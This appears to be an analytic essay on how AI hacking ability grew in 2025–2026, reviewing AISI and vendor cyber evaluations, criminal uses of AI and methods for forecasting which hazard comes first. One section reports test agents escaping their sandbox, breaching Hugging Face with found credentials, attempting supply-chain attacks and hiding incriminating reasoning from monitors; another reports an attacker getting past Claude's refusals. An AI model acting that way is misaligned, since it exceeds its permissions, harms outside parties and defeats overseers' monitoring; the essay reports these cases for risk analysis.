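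That head start may not last long. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level in AISI's tests. AISI also found that models anyone can download, and whose safeguards users can remove, were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones at hacking in 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed. A gap of that length would make abilities like those of Mythos Preview publicly available by early 2027 at the latest. However, AISI cautioned that its measurements did not show whether downloadable models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

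### The first model to take over AISI's small network

AISI tested Mythos Preview itself, so the evidence for the model's ability does not come only from Anthropic. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into one deliberately flawed system. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level tasks of this kind, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

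The harder test used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that no model had fully taken over in 2025. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

Three successes in 10 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65% for the true success rate. AISI also limited how much text the model could process in each attempt. The model's performance was still improving when it reached that limit, so it might have done better with a higher one.

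But the network was an easy target. It had no defenders and lacked many common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. Mythos Preview also failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulation of an industrial plant. It got stuck among the plant's ordinary computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

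A later version of Mythos Preview did complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version took over the small network in 6 of 10 attempts and the earlier version in 3 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.5 also succeeded in 3 of 10.

The Decoder reported that AISI believes hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. This fits METR's results, which showed the time horizon growing quickly over the same period. It also means a company could produce a dangerous hacking model while trying to improve its programming.

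### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI warned in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical for hacking, citing significant advances in programming agents as well as in hacking. It published more detail on 1 September.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits. OpenAI worried that the model might have read about some of these flaws during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in the part of a browser that runs code from websites, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra was much more successful than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and wrote far less text. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

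OpenAI's experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found new flaws in both. OpenAI reported that Astra had combined these flaws into attacks that could take control of a computer through the browser or give an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

These results are strong evidence that Astra could do what only a few human specialists can. They are weaker evidence that it met the first of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical. That condition refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described success against only one browser and one operating system. However, OpenAI may have had unpublished evidence, and a model needs to meet only one of the two conditions to count as Critical.

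Irregular, the outside company that had seen no improvement in an earlier OpenAI model, saw a large one this time. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra and Sol on three sets of problems, one of which involves finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaws in real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Unknown flaws in real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
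| Unknown flaws in real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Unknown flaws in real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Complete attacks from start to finish | 27% | 59% |

Both models did better on the hard problems than on the medium ones, so Irregular's labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a problem is for a model. The gains were still large at all three levels below elite. Neither model solved an elite problem, and Astra failed against fully hardened targets, which suggests that Astra still could not hack some systems in September.

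OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, but initially limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI relied on separate filters and account monitoring to catch the attempts that Astra did not refuse.

### AISI's hardest network

After Mythos Preview's success in April, AISI built harder networks. It designed the hardest, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the network's defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the network in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra is a newer version of Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

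Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted weaknesses in its earlier networks for the models to find, but it planted none in this one, so the models had to find a way in that the designers had tried to block. AISI told the models to gain control of the research division's computers and gave them no other guidance.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
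|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. With so few runs, its true success rate could be as low as about 74%, but even that is far better than Mythos Preview did on a much easier network seven months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra was also nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, at less than half the cost. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra completed only 11 runs because an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

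AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had thought the network would "hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models proposed explanations for what they saw, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had never seen a model do in one of its simulated networks.

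*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that would make the public versions of the models refuse. Automatic security software ran on the network, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to alarms. AISI had also turned off some of Windows' built-in protections because they did not work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security updates.

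A network configuration error also helped the models by letting them reach protected internal systems directly. AISI had meant them to break into the company's outward-facing computers first, so the runs do not show that the models could have completed the attack as designed. However, Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed every time, so the error alone did not make the network easy.

The biggest difference between the test and a real attack is probably that no one was defending the network. A security team would have many chances to notice an intruder who spent 15 hours experimenting on its network, and the models had no reason to avoid detection. At $168 per success, an attacker could afford to fail often, but each failure might alert the target. The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services, which most companies now rely on. Cloud services might make a real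 company harder to attack, while old, forgotten computers might make it easier.

Zorz notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a skilled attacker.

AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. They seem to fit the second condition in OpenAI's definition best, since the models had only a general goal and devised new techniques to attack a hardened target. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. In May 2025, the agency had considered fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely up to 2027. That forecast now looks much less likely to hold, although a simulation with no defenders can't prove it wrong.

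### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent that can hack may cause harm without a criminal directing it. In 2023 Amodei placed systems that are hard to control among the long-term risks, but a case occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. According to OpenAI's incident report, agents that were supposed to stay in a closed environment began communicating with one another, exploited a flaw to reach the internet, and used login details they found there to enter Hugging Face and other outside services. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, and reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI paused some of its training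 for two weeks and built a test that tempts models to attack the systems around them instead of doing their assigned task. Sol tried this in about half of the trials (OpenAI has published figures of 56% and 48%), and Astra in none. But independent testers did see Astra exceed its limits, Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI also acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which is one of the main things the company monitors.

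### What criminals and states have done with AI

In a CSIS analysis published after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Jiwon Lim called fears of autonomous AI attacks "understandable, but misplaced". Lim argued that the urgent problem was that AI was making existing kinds of attack faster, cheaper and easier, and that defenders who concentrated on exotic new flaws might neglect the weaknesses that most attackers use.

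Much of the evidence supports this. In one count, 82% of intrusions in 2025 involved no malware, and many attackers logged in with stolen passwords. An attacker who can trick an employee into revealing a password has little need for a zero-day. Microsoft found that people were about 4.5 times as likely to click on phishing emails written by AI as on conventional ones. In leaked internal messages, members of one ransomware gang discussed using ChatGPT to write phishing emails.

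CSIS also cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose by 89% between 2024 and 2025. Some of that rise could come from existing attackers adopting AI. If a gang that already carried out 100 attacks a year started using a chatbot, its attacks could begin to count towards the total, even if the chatbot made them no more frequent or successful.

In 2025 and 2026, one person used ChatGPT and Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Claude refused at first, but 40 minutes later the attacker had got around its safeguards and started the live operation. The models helped search hundreds of servers and improve the attacker's tools. The attacker still directed every stage, so AI seems to have let one capable person do the work of a small team.

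North Korean workers have used AI to get jobs at Western technology companies under false names. They use it to create fake photographs, disguise their faces in video interviews, and do the work of three or four jobs at once. CSIS puts the proceeds at about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Earning that much from salaries of $150,000 would take more than 13,000 jobs, so the figure probably includes thefts. It is also unclear how much of the money North Korea would have made without AI.

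Other experiments achieved less. Russian military hackers built a language model into malware, but CrowdStrike concluded that this did not make it meaningfully more effective or sophisticated. For as little as $300, criminals can subscribe to AI tools that write malicious code, but the code often contains serious errors.

In 2024 the NCSC expected the least skilled hackers to gain the most from AI in nearly every stage of an attack. CrowdStrike later judged that moderately skilled groups would gain the most, because they know enough to spot and correct a model's mistakes but previously lacked the staff to work at the speed AI allows. Unskilled criminals often can't tell when the model is wrong, which was also a problem for the beginners in the Active Site laboratory trial.

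### How well the CSIS argument has held up

CSIS considered autonomous attacks "largely aspirational" when the best-known example was the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, in which people still made the main decisions. The Hugging Face break-in is a stronger example because the agents attacked an outside company without being told to and without human help. However, it happened by accident during a test with powerful unreleased models, so it shows that autonomous attacks on real companies are possible, but not that criminals can carry them out.

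Attackers appear to be moving in that direction. In November 2026 the NCSC published advice on attacks made with "agentic offensive frameworks", software for running AI agents as hackers. Its title, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, is close to a summary of Lim's argument. Attackers can hand more of the work to agents and still rely on old passwords and missing updates.

The argument therefore describes the harm up to 2026 well, but is a less reliable guide to what comes next. Lim acknowledged a large gap between what models could do in a laboratory and what attackers were using, and noted that Mythos Preview was available only to selected companies. OpenAI has since released a more capable model to the public, with safeguards that stop most but not all forbidden requests. If safeguards fail, or if downloadable models catch up, attackers will be able to find new flaws cheaply as well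 as exploit familiar ones.

### Fast growth in ability and unclear growth in harm

Hacking was arguably the dangerous capability that grew fastest in 2026. In March no model had taken over AISI's small, weakly defended network, and by November a model could reliably take over a hardened network. Over a similar period, Astra made almost no progress on two of OpenAI's tests of pathogen design. But hazards have no common unit, so a 64-fold increase in time horizon can't be compared with a 13-point shift in a voter's opinion. Persuasion may also have improved quickly with fewer people measuring it.

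It is much harder to rank these capabilities by the harm they have done. AI has clearly contributed to more documented crimes through hacking and deception than through biology, where no attack is publicly known. The largest sum in the CSIS account comes from a scheme that depended heavily on false identities. The thousands of zero-days that Mythos Preview found are the most impressive evidence of ability, but CSIS does not link any of them to a victim. None of these cases comes close to $10 billion, Karnofsky's lower figure for a catastrophe, and in most of them nobody knows how much of the loss was due to AI.

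A large computer failure is not necessarily evidence of AI hacking. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, not a cyberattack, crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. AI could contribute to such failures indirectly if organisations rush to fix the flaws it finds and make mistakes in the repairs.

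## Why hacking came first and how to forecast the order of hazards

At least four things could explain why AI advanced so quickly in hacking. A computer can check whether a piece of code works, so developers can train models on code by trial and error. Coding also earns AI companies a lot of money. Hacking needs no laboratory, and many people were breaking into computers long before AI could help them.

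Comparing hacking with biology and persuasion is a rough test of these explanations. If hacking shares an advantage with a hazard that developed more slowly, that advantage can't be the whole reason hacking came first.

| Question | Hacking | Biology | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a computer check success? | Usually | On written tests, but rarely in a laboratory | Not directly, because people have to report whether they changed their minds |
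| Is the skill close to something AI companies sell? | Very close | Partly, through drug research | Partly, through advertising and sales |
| Can a model do the work without a laboratory? | Yes | Only the planning and design | Yes |
| Are many people already trying to do harm this way? | Yes | Very few | Yes |

### Training by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can judge each attempt quickly, cheaply and correctly.

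*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a hacking task in which the model receives a piece of software and a description of a known flaw, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. OSS-Fuzz, a project that searches open-source software for bugs, supplies tens of thousands of examples that people have confirmed, far more than any other security task offers.

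Checking the answers is hard because a large program can crash in dozens of ways, and the model may trigger the wrong crash. One common check runs the input on both the flawed program and the repaired one, and counts a success if only the flawed one crashes. But if the repair was incomplete, both versions crash, so the check rejects a correct answer and the model learns from that error.

Models don't necessarily need such training to become good hackers. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), Anthropic reported that the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview "emerged as a downstream consequence" of general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Automatic checking may therefore have improved models' hacking mostly by making them better programmers.

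Persuasion doesn't fit this explanation well. Only people can say whether they have changed their minds, which makes feedback slow and expensive, yet by mid-2026 models were beating champion debaters. Extra training on past conversations had added little to the leading models' persuasiveness, so most of that persuasiveness probably came from general ability.

There is good evidence that such a general ability exists. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study of 591 language models in which scores on twelve tests had an average correlation of 0.73, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single number and finds that this number predicts most test scores well. A related analysis found a second, smaller pattern, common among Claude models, in which models are strong at coding but weak at vision and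 mathematics.

If general ability drives most progress, hazards should arrive largely in order of how much ability they require, though training on code could bring hacking forward. But correlations between skills across models don't show that every skill improves at the same speed. OpenAI's Astra, for example, improved greatly at hacking but barely improved on two tests of pathogen design.

The best evidence that automatic checking matters may come from comparing tasks within biology, because the market and the potential attackers are much the same for every task. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, models did best on well-documented tasks centred on code, where they beat human experts. They were closer to the experts' level on tasks that required biological creativity.

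### The money in coding

By September 2025, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, had annualised revenue of more than $500 million, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Even people who expected rapid progress in AI underestimated AI companies' revenue. The median respondent to the AI 2025 survey predicted combined annualised revenue of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, which Epoch AI estimates was about 4.8 times as much as a year earlier. These totals include chatbot subscriptions, so they don't show how much came from coding.

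AI companies also employ many programmers, so a model that writes good code can speed up work on the next model. This would give them a reason to improve their models' coding even if they sold no coding products.

However, coding may have attracted money because models were already good at it. Customers had little reason to pay for programming agents until the agents worked, and companies might have invested as heavily in biology if early models had been equally useful to drug developers. Advertising is a huge industry too, so potential revenue alone can't explain why coding got ahead.

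Forecasts based on commercial effort have a mixed record. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test on which companies were competing, and underestimated it in hacking, which companies had less reason to advertise. Commercial incentives may help predict where companies will direct their effort, but they are less useful for predicting how quickly that effort will produce results.

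### The need for a laboratory

A model can find a software flaw, write the code to exploit it and carry out the attack entirely on a computer. But someone making a pathogen has to obtain materials and equipment and get an experiment to work.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes the distance to harm as a ladder. Each attacker starts with some rungs in place and AI adds others, but some may still be missing. For example, a model might explain how to enrich uranium without supplying the centrifuges. That advice could be valuable to a government that already has the equipment but almost useless to a novice.

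Automation might eventually provide some of the missing steps. Experts told the Nuclear Threat Initiative for its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* that cloud laboratories, which customers operate remotely, could automate particular procedures but not the full range of a researcher's work. SecureBio tried having a model run an industry-standard laboratory robot, but a person had to give the model the kit's instructions, the positions of the chemicals and webcam photographs of the robot.

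The need for a laboratory helps explain why high scores in biology have not led to a known attack. It does less to explain Astra's weak results in pathogen design, since those tests took place entirely on a computer. The need for laboratory work could still have slowed progress there, because models learn biology partly from experimental data, and NTI calls data a critical bottleneck.

Persuasion, like hacking, needs no laboratory, but the mass propaganda that Kokotajlo feared had not appeared by 2026. Being able to do everything on a computer helps a model cause harm quickly only if there are no other obstacles.

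### Attackers who were already there

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) reproduces RAND's scale of attackers. Amateurs, at the bottom, have up to $1,000 and a few days to work. Criminal groups in the middle have about ten experienced professionals and up to $1 million. The most capable states, at the top, can put about 1,000 people and $1 billion into one operation. One level below the top, budgets reach $10 million, and RAND counts more than 100 operations a year.

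All of these groups can use a better hacking tool as soon as they get one. There is no comparable group of people making biological weapons.

The number of attackers is a good reason to expect early misuse, but it can't directly explain the hacking ability of Mythos Preview and Astra, because criminals didn't train them. Attackers may have contributed indirectly, since decades of attacks gave defenders a reason to collect software flaws and hold hacking contests, which later gave AI developers training examples and test problems.

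Persuasion also had many potential users, because governments, advertisers and political campaigns constantly try to change people's minds. But these users lacked an audience willing to talk to their models.

Automatic checking and revenue therefore mostly help explain why models became good at hacking, while the lack of physical work and the supply of attackers help explain why misuse followed so quickly. Models also became more capable in biology, but ability alone was far from enough to cause harm. The same gap seems to have existed in persuasion, though for a different reason.

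### Whether biology is catching up

SecureBio, which helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, argued in August 2026 that hacking had come first and biology was following. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, it warned that a model could gain dangerous biological abilities and surprise governments the way Mythos Preview had.

Its main evidence is the Bio Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on several tests into one number. The tests range from solving laboratory problems to writing code for laboratory machines. SecureBio calculates the index with the same method Epoch AI uses for its index of general AI ability, and runs the tests with the same settings for every model. The public results cover nine companies and more than three years.

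The index has risen clearly across generations of models. Some newer models score below older ones from the same family because the index penalizes them for refusing risky questions. SecureBio says leading models are still improving on the questions they answer.

This is evidence that AI improved outside coding too. But the rise in written scores is still compatible with the idea that models improve fastest where checking is easy, because a computer can mark a multiple-choice question about viruses as easily as it can run a program. In SecureBio's evaluation, an unreleased model scored higher than every expert on the written tests, but the results were less conclusive on longer agentic tasks.

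A commenter on SecureBio's essay asked how anyone could show that a higher index made a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory, and not just better at structured tests. The Active Site trial comes closest to answering this, and it found no clear benefit on its main measure. It used models from mid-2025, so it can't show what the more capable models of 2026 would do.

What counts as "catching up" also depends on how capability is measured. On written tests, biology was arguably ahead of hacking. In 2025 the best models outscored nearly all virologists but still failed about half of the UK AI Security Institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks. But by 2026 models could carry out whole hacking attacks, and nobody had shown that a model could do the equivalent in biology, so by that measure hacking was ahead.

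SecureBio also has an interest in this argument, since it develops biology tests and wants governments to support more independent testing. Still, its claim that the danger will be harder to recognise in biology is convincing. A break-in either succeeds or fails, but a model can give a would-be biological attacker a little more help each year without any single result that everyone would accept as showing that a dangerous capability had arrived.

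### How AI 2027 reasoned about hacking

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) started from what AI companies would want to train. In its scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains its models to speed up AI research. The models become especially good at this because the company prioritizes it, has plenty of its own code for them to learn from, and can easily score their programming automatically.

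In the scenario, OpenBrain's model is "a good hacker" by late 2025 because of the same training that teaches it to program and browse the web. A year after the scenario was published, Anthropic gave much the same explanation for Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Correctly predicting the reason is more impressive than predicting only that AI would get better at hacking.

However, AI 2027 predicted that AI would become able to hack and to help design biological weapons at about the same time. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that a model good at hacking could also give substantial help to terrorists designing such weapons, because the model would have expert knowledge of every field and could search the web. They did not compare how soon either ability would cause harm.

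Dean, one of the scenario's authors, made more precise forecasts of hacking in *Security Forecast*. He expected the best model to solve 80% of the Cybench hacking problems by December 2025 and all of them by December 2026. The best published score at the end of 2025 was 82%, far above the median forecast in the AI 2025 survey. Dean had the advantage of writing a few months after the survey. His forecast covered unreleased models and allowed ten submissions for each problem, so it is not strictly comparable to the published score.

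For harder tasks, Dean estimated that in December 2026 a model would succeed half the time at jobs that take a top five-person team five hours, or 25 hours of work in total. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the AI Security Institute's small network, which would take one person about 20 hours. One person's hours are not equivalent to a team's, but progress seems to have roughly kept up with Dean's forecast.

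Part of his reasoning has held up less well. He assumed that hacking ability would be highly correlated with how much AI speeds up AI research, and expected a speed-up of 1.3 times by the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project later concluded that the actual speed-up by then was similar to what it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. Hacking scores reached the predicted level anyway. The two abilities may be less correlated than he thought, or programming ability may have been enough to improve hacking before it did much to speed up research as a whole.

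### How the scenario has been graded

Published gradings of AI 2027 mostly measure whether the whole scenario is on schedule. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review six months after the scenario's publication, judged reality to be about one month behind. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress on measurable predictions was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, though averaging the individual predictions gave 75%. In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

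These percentages can't show whether the scenario put the hazards in the right order. The order would still be right if every ability arrived 30% later than predicted, and it could be wrong even if the timing were perfect on average.

The individual verdicts are more helpful. In February the AI Futures Project judged AI very strong at helping people hack but said it was unclear how well it could hack alone. Mythos Preview removed much of that doubt two months later. The group also considered the biological prediction on track, because OpenAI had raised its rating to High and Anthropic had introduced ASL-3. That verdict looks generous, since both companies had acted as a precaution.

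The scenario overestimated progress in one of the abilities its forecast relied on. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. Its revenue prediction was more accurate. It predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion.

The August update called the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate. It considered the next chapter, in which China's government merges the country's AI projects, more of a miss. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had also done better on technology than on society. What companies train for may be a good guide to what their models will be able to do, but it is little help in predicting how governments or the public will respond.

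The AI Futures Project also had an easier task than the forecasters of 2023. By April 2025 it could see reasoning models improving at code and hacking, and its hacking prediction was for the end of that year. It says its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 relied heavily on extending existing trends, so it is hard to know how much its theory about training added.

### From the date of an ability to the date of harm

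A forecaster could treat the ability and the harm separately:

date of harm = date of ability + delay

When a model gains a dangerous ability depends on factors such as training methods, data and investment. How long it then takes attackers to cause harm with that ability depends on when they get access to the model, what physical work remains, how many people want to attack, and how well others defend against them.

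Access can take time because developers may restrict their strongest models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, and Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for such dangers, estimated that competitors would need 6 to 18 months to match it, according to FutureSearch. OpenAI matched it in less than six months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put Chinese models about four months behind American ones by Epoch AI's general index. But it questioned that figure, which implied that China already had a model as capable as Mythos Preview, because that seemed false. The gap in a particular dangerous ability may also differ from the gap in general ability.

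Motive matters because it affects how often people try to cause harm. If one attempt in 50 causes the harm in question, the average wait at 100 attempts a year would be six months. The database that Mouton and colleagues cite lists 36 biological attacks in 50 years, and at that rate the average wait would be almost 70 years. AI could shorten the wait by making each attempt more likely to succeed or by encouraging more people to try.

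Defenders can lengthen the delay by repairing software, screening orders for synthetic DNA or detecting an attack early. They can do some of this work while attackers are still waiting for access. If access takes six months and repairs take four, and both start on the same day, the delay is six months, not ten. A forecaster who adds up the time for every obstacle will therefore often predict too late a date. But some abilities may never lead to serious harm, so a forecast should include a probability of "never".

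### An invented example

A hypothetical forecaster thinks the biological ability will arrive in 2025 (60%) or 2027 (40%), and the hacking ability in 2026 (70%) or 2028 (30%). The forecaster expects harm from biology one year (20%) or six years (80%) after that ability arrives, and harm from hacking in the same year as the ability or one year later (50% each). To keep the arithmetic simple, the example treats these outcomes as independent.

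Biology has a 60% chance of arriving in 2025, in which case it comes first in ability no matter when hacking arrives. It also comes first if it arrives in 2027 and hacking arrives in 2028, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%. The total probability that biology comes first in ability is 72%.

Adding the delays gives the following dates for harm.

| Year of first harm | Biology | Hacking |
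|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 12% | 35% |
| 2027 | – | 35% |
| 2028 | 8% | 15% |
| 2029 | – | 15% |
| 2031 | 48% | – |
| 2033 | 32% | – |

There is a 9% chance that biology causes harm before hacking does. This combines a 7.8% chance that biology causes harm in 2026 and hacking does so later (0.12 × 0.65) with a 1.2% chance that biology causes harm in 2028 and hacking does so in 2029 (0.08 × 0.15). There is a 5.4% chance that both cause harm in the same year, and an 85.6% chance that hacking does so first.

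The forecaster could therefore tell one audience that biology will probably come first and another that hacking almost certainly will, without changing any beliefs. If neither audience learned which kind of "first" the forecaster meant, one of them would later think the forecast had failed.

The example also shows that, in a case like this, research on the delay would help much more than research on ability, which is what most AI tests measure. If the forecaster became certain that the biological ability would arrive in 2025, the chance of biology causing harm first would rise only from 9% to 13%. It would rise to 45% if the forecaster instead became certain that the delay would be one year.

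Treating the outcomes as independent is unrealistic, since faster general progress would probably bring both abilities forward. If the dates are as closely linked as the forecaster's probabilities allow, biology's chance of being the first ability to arrive rises from 72% to 90%, but its chance of causing harm first stays at 9%. Other numbers would give different results, and the link could matter more if the delays were similar.

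### Practical rules

A forecaster should say which sense of "first" a prediction concerns and write a question that someone else could settle. "Will biology or hacking come first?" is too vague. A better question is "Will biology or hacking be the first to cause $10 billion in damage in an attack that would have failed without AI?" It might be hard to establish that the attack would have failed, so the question should also name who will decide.

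Forecasting the order of hazards requires measuring them all on one scale, but even two results from the same test can be hard to compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares safety reports from three companies, two of which used an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test with slightly different questions. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave margins of error but no human scores, while the reports on o3 and Claude Opus 4 gave human scores but no margins of error.

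According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, automatically graded questions are the only kind of evaluation that people can easily compare across companies and over time. But these tests become saturated, meaning that scores have little room left to rise. One review cited in *One Capability or Many?* found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes the same problem in hacking. A forecaster who compares a saturated biology test with a new hacking test could wrongly conclude that AI's biology skills have stopped improving.

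Hazards could be compared by the kind of human a model can match at the whole task, or by the losses expected in a given year. Expected losses are closer to what matters, but they are harder to estimate and combine a hazard's date with its severity. Forecasters should therefore give a probability for each year and, separately, a range for the damage if the event happens. Readers can then see whether someone ranks biology first because they expect it soon or because they think it would do the most damage.

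Forecasters should also set their categories in advance, so that a company can't void a question by changing its policy, as OpenAI did when it stopped rating persuasion. The AI 2025 survey could have included OpenAI's 2023 definitions and named an independent panel to apply them if the company changed its policy. This would have taken more work than waiting for OpenAI's announcements, but it would have produced a result for persuasion.

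Finally, a forecast should allow for people acting on the warning. SecureBio calls the early access that defenders got to Mythos Preview an "ad hoc success", because it depended on one company's choice. Forecasters would be better able to tell a successful precaution from a mistaken warning if they made two forecasts, one assuming that developers restrict access for six months and one assuming that they release the model immediately. Only one of these conditions will occur, so the other forecast can't be tested directly. But the forecasters will have said in advance how much difference the precaution should make, so they can't claim later that it prevented everything.

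### How much one history can teach

All these lessons come from one history and a handful of forecasts, which is a fair objection to them. Three hazards can arrive in only six orders, so a random guess has a one-in-six chance of getting the whole order right. Many people made predictions, so at least one of them would probably have looked wise by 2026, even by chance.

The four explanations are also easier to think of now that the result is known. Hacking has all four advantages, so its early arrival can't show which of them mattered. Perhaps only automatic checking did, or only the market for coding. If biology had advanced first, people might have credited the enormous scientific literature that models can learn from and the money to be made from new drugs.

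Steinhardt's 2023 forecast partly guards against this kind of hindsight, because he named automatic feedback and freedom from slow physical experiments as advantages before the results came in. *AI 2027* made a similar argument in advance about training on code. Two successful arguments are better than an explanation invented afterwards, but they are not independent, since both rely on the same idea about how models learn.

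Forecasters could get more evidence by making predictions about many small tasks instead of three large hazards. If automatic checking is the main cause, models should improve faster at the parts of biology that a computer can score than at equally difficult parts that it can't. That gap should narrow if cloud laboratories start returning quick, reliable results that developers can use for training. If models improve just as fast without such feedback, general ability would be the better explanation, and forecasters would have less reason to expect the next hazard to resemble hacking.
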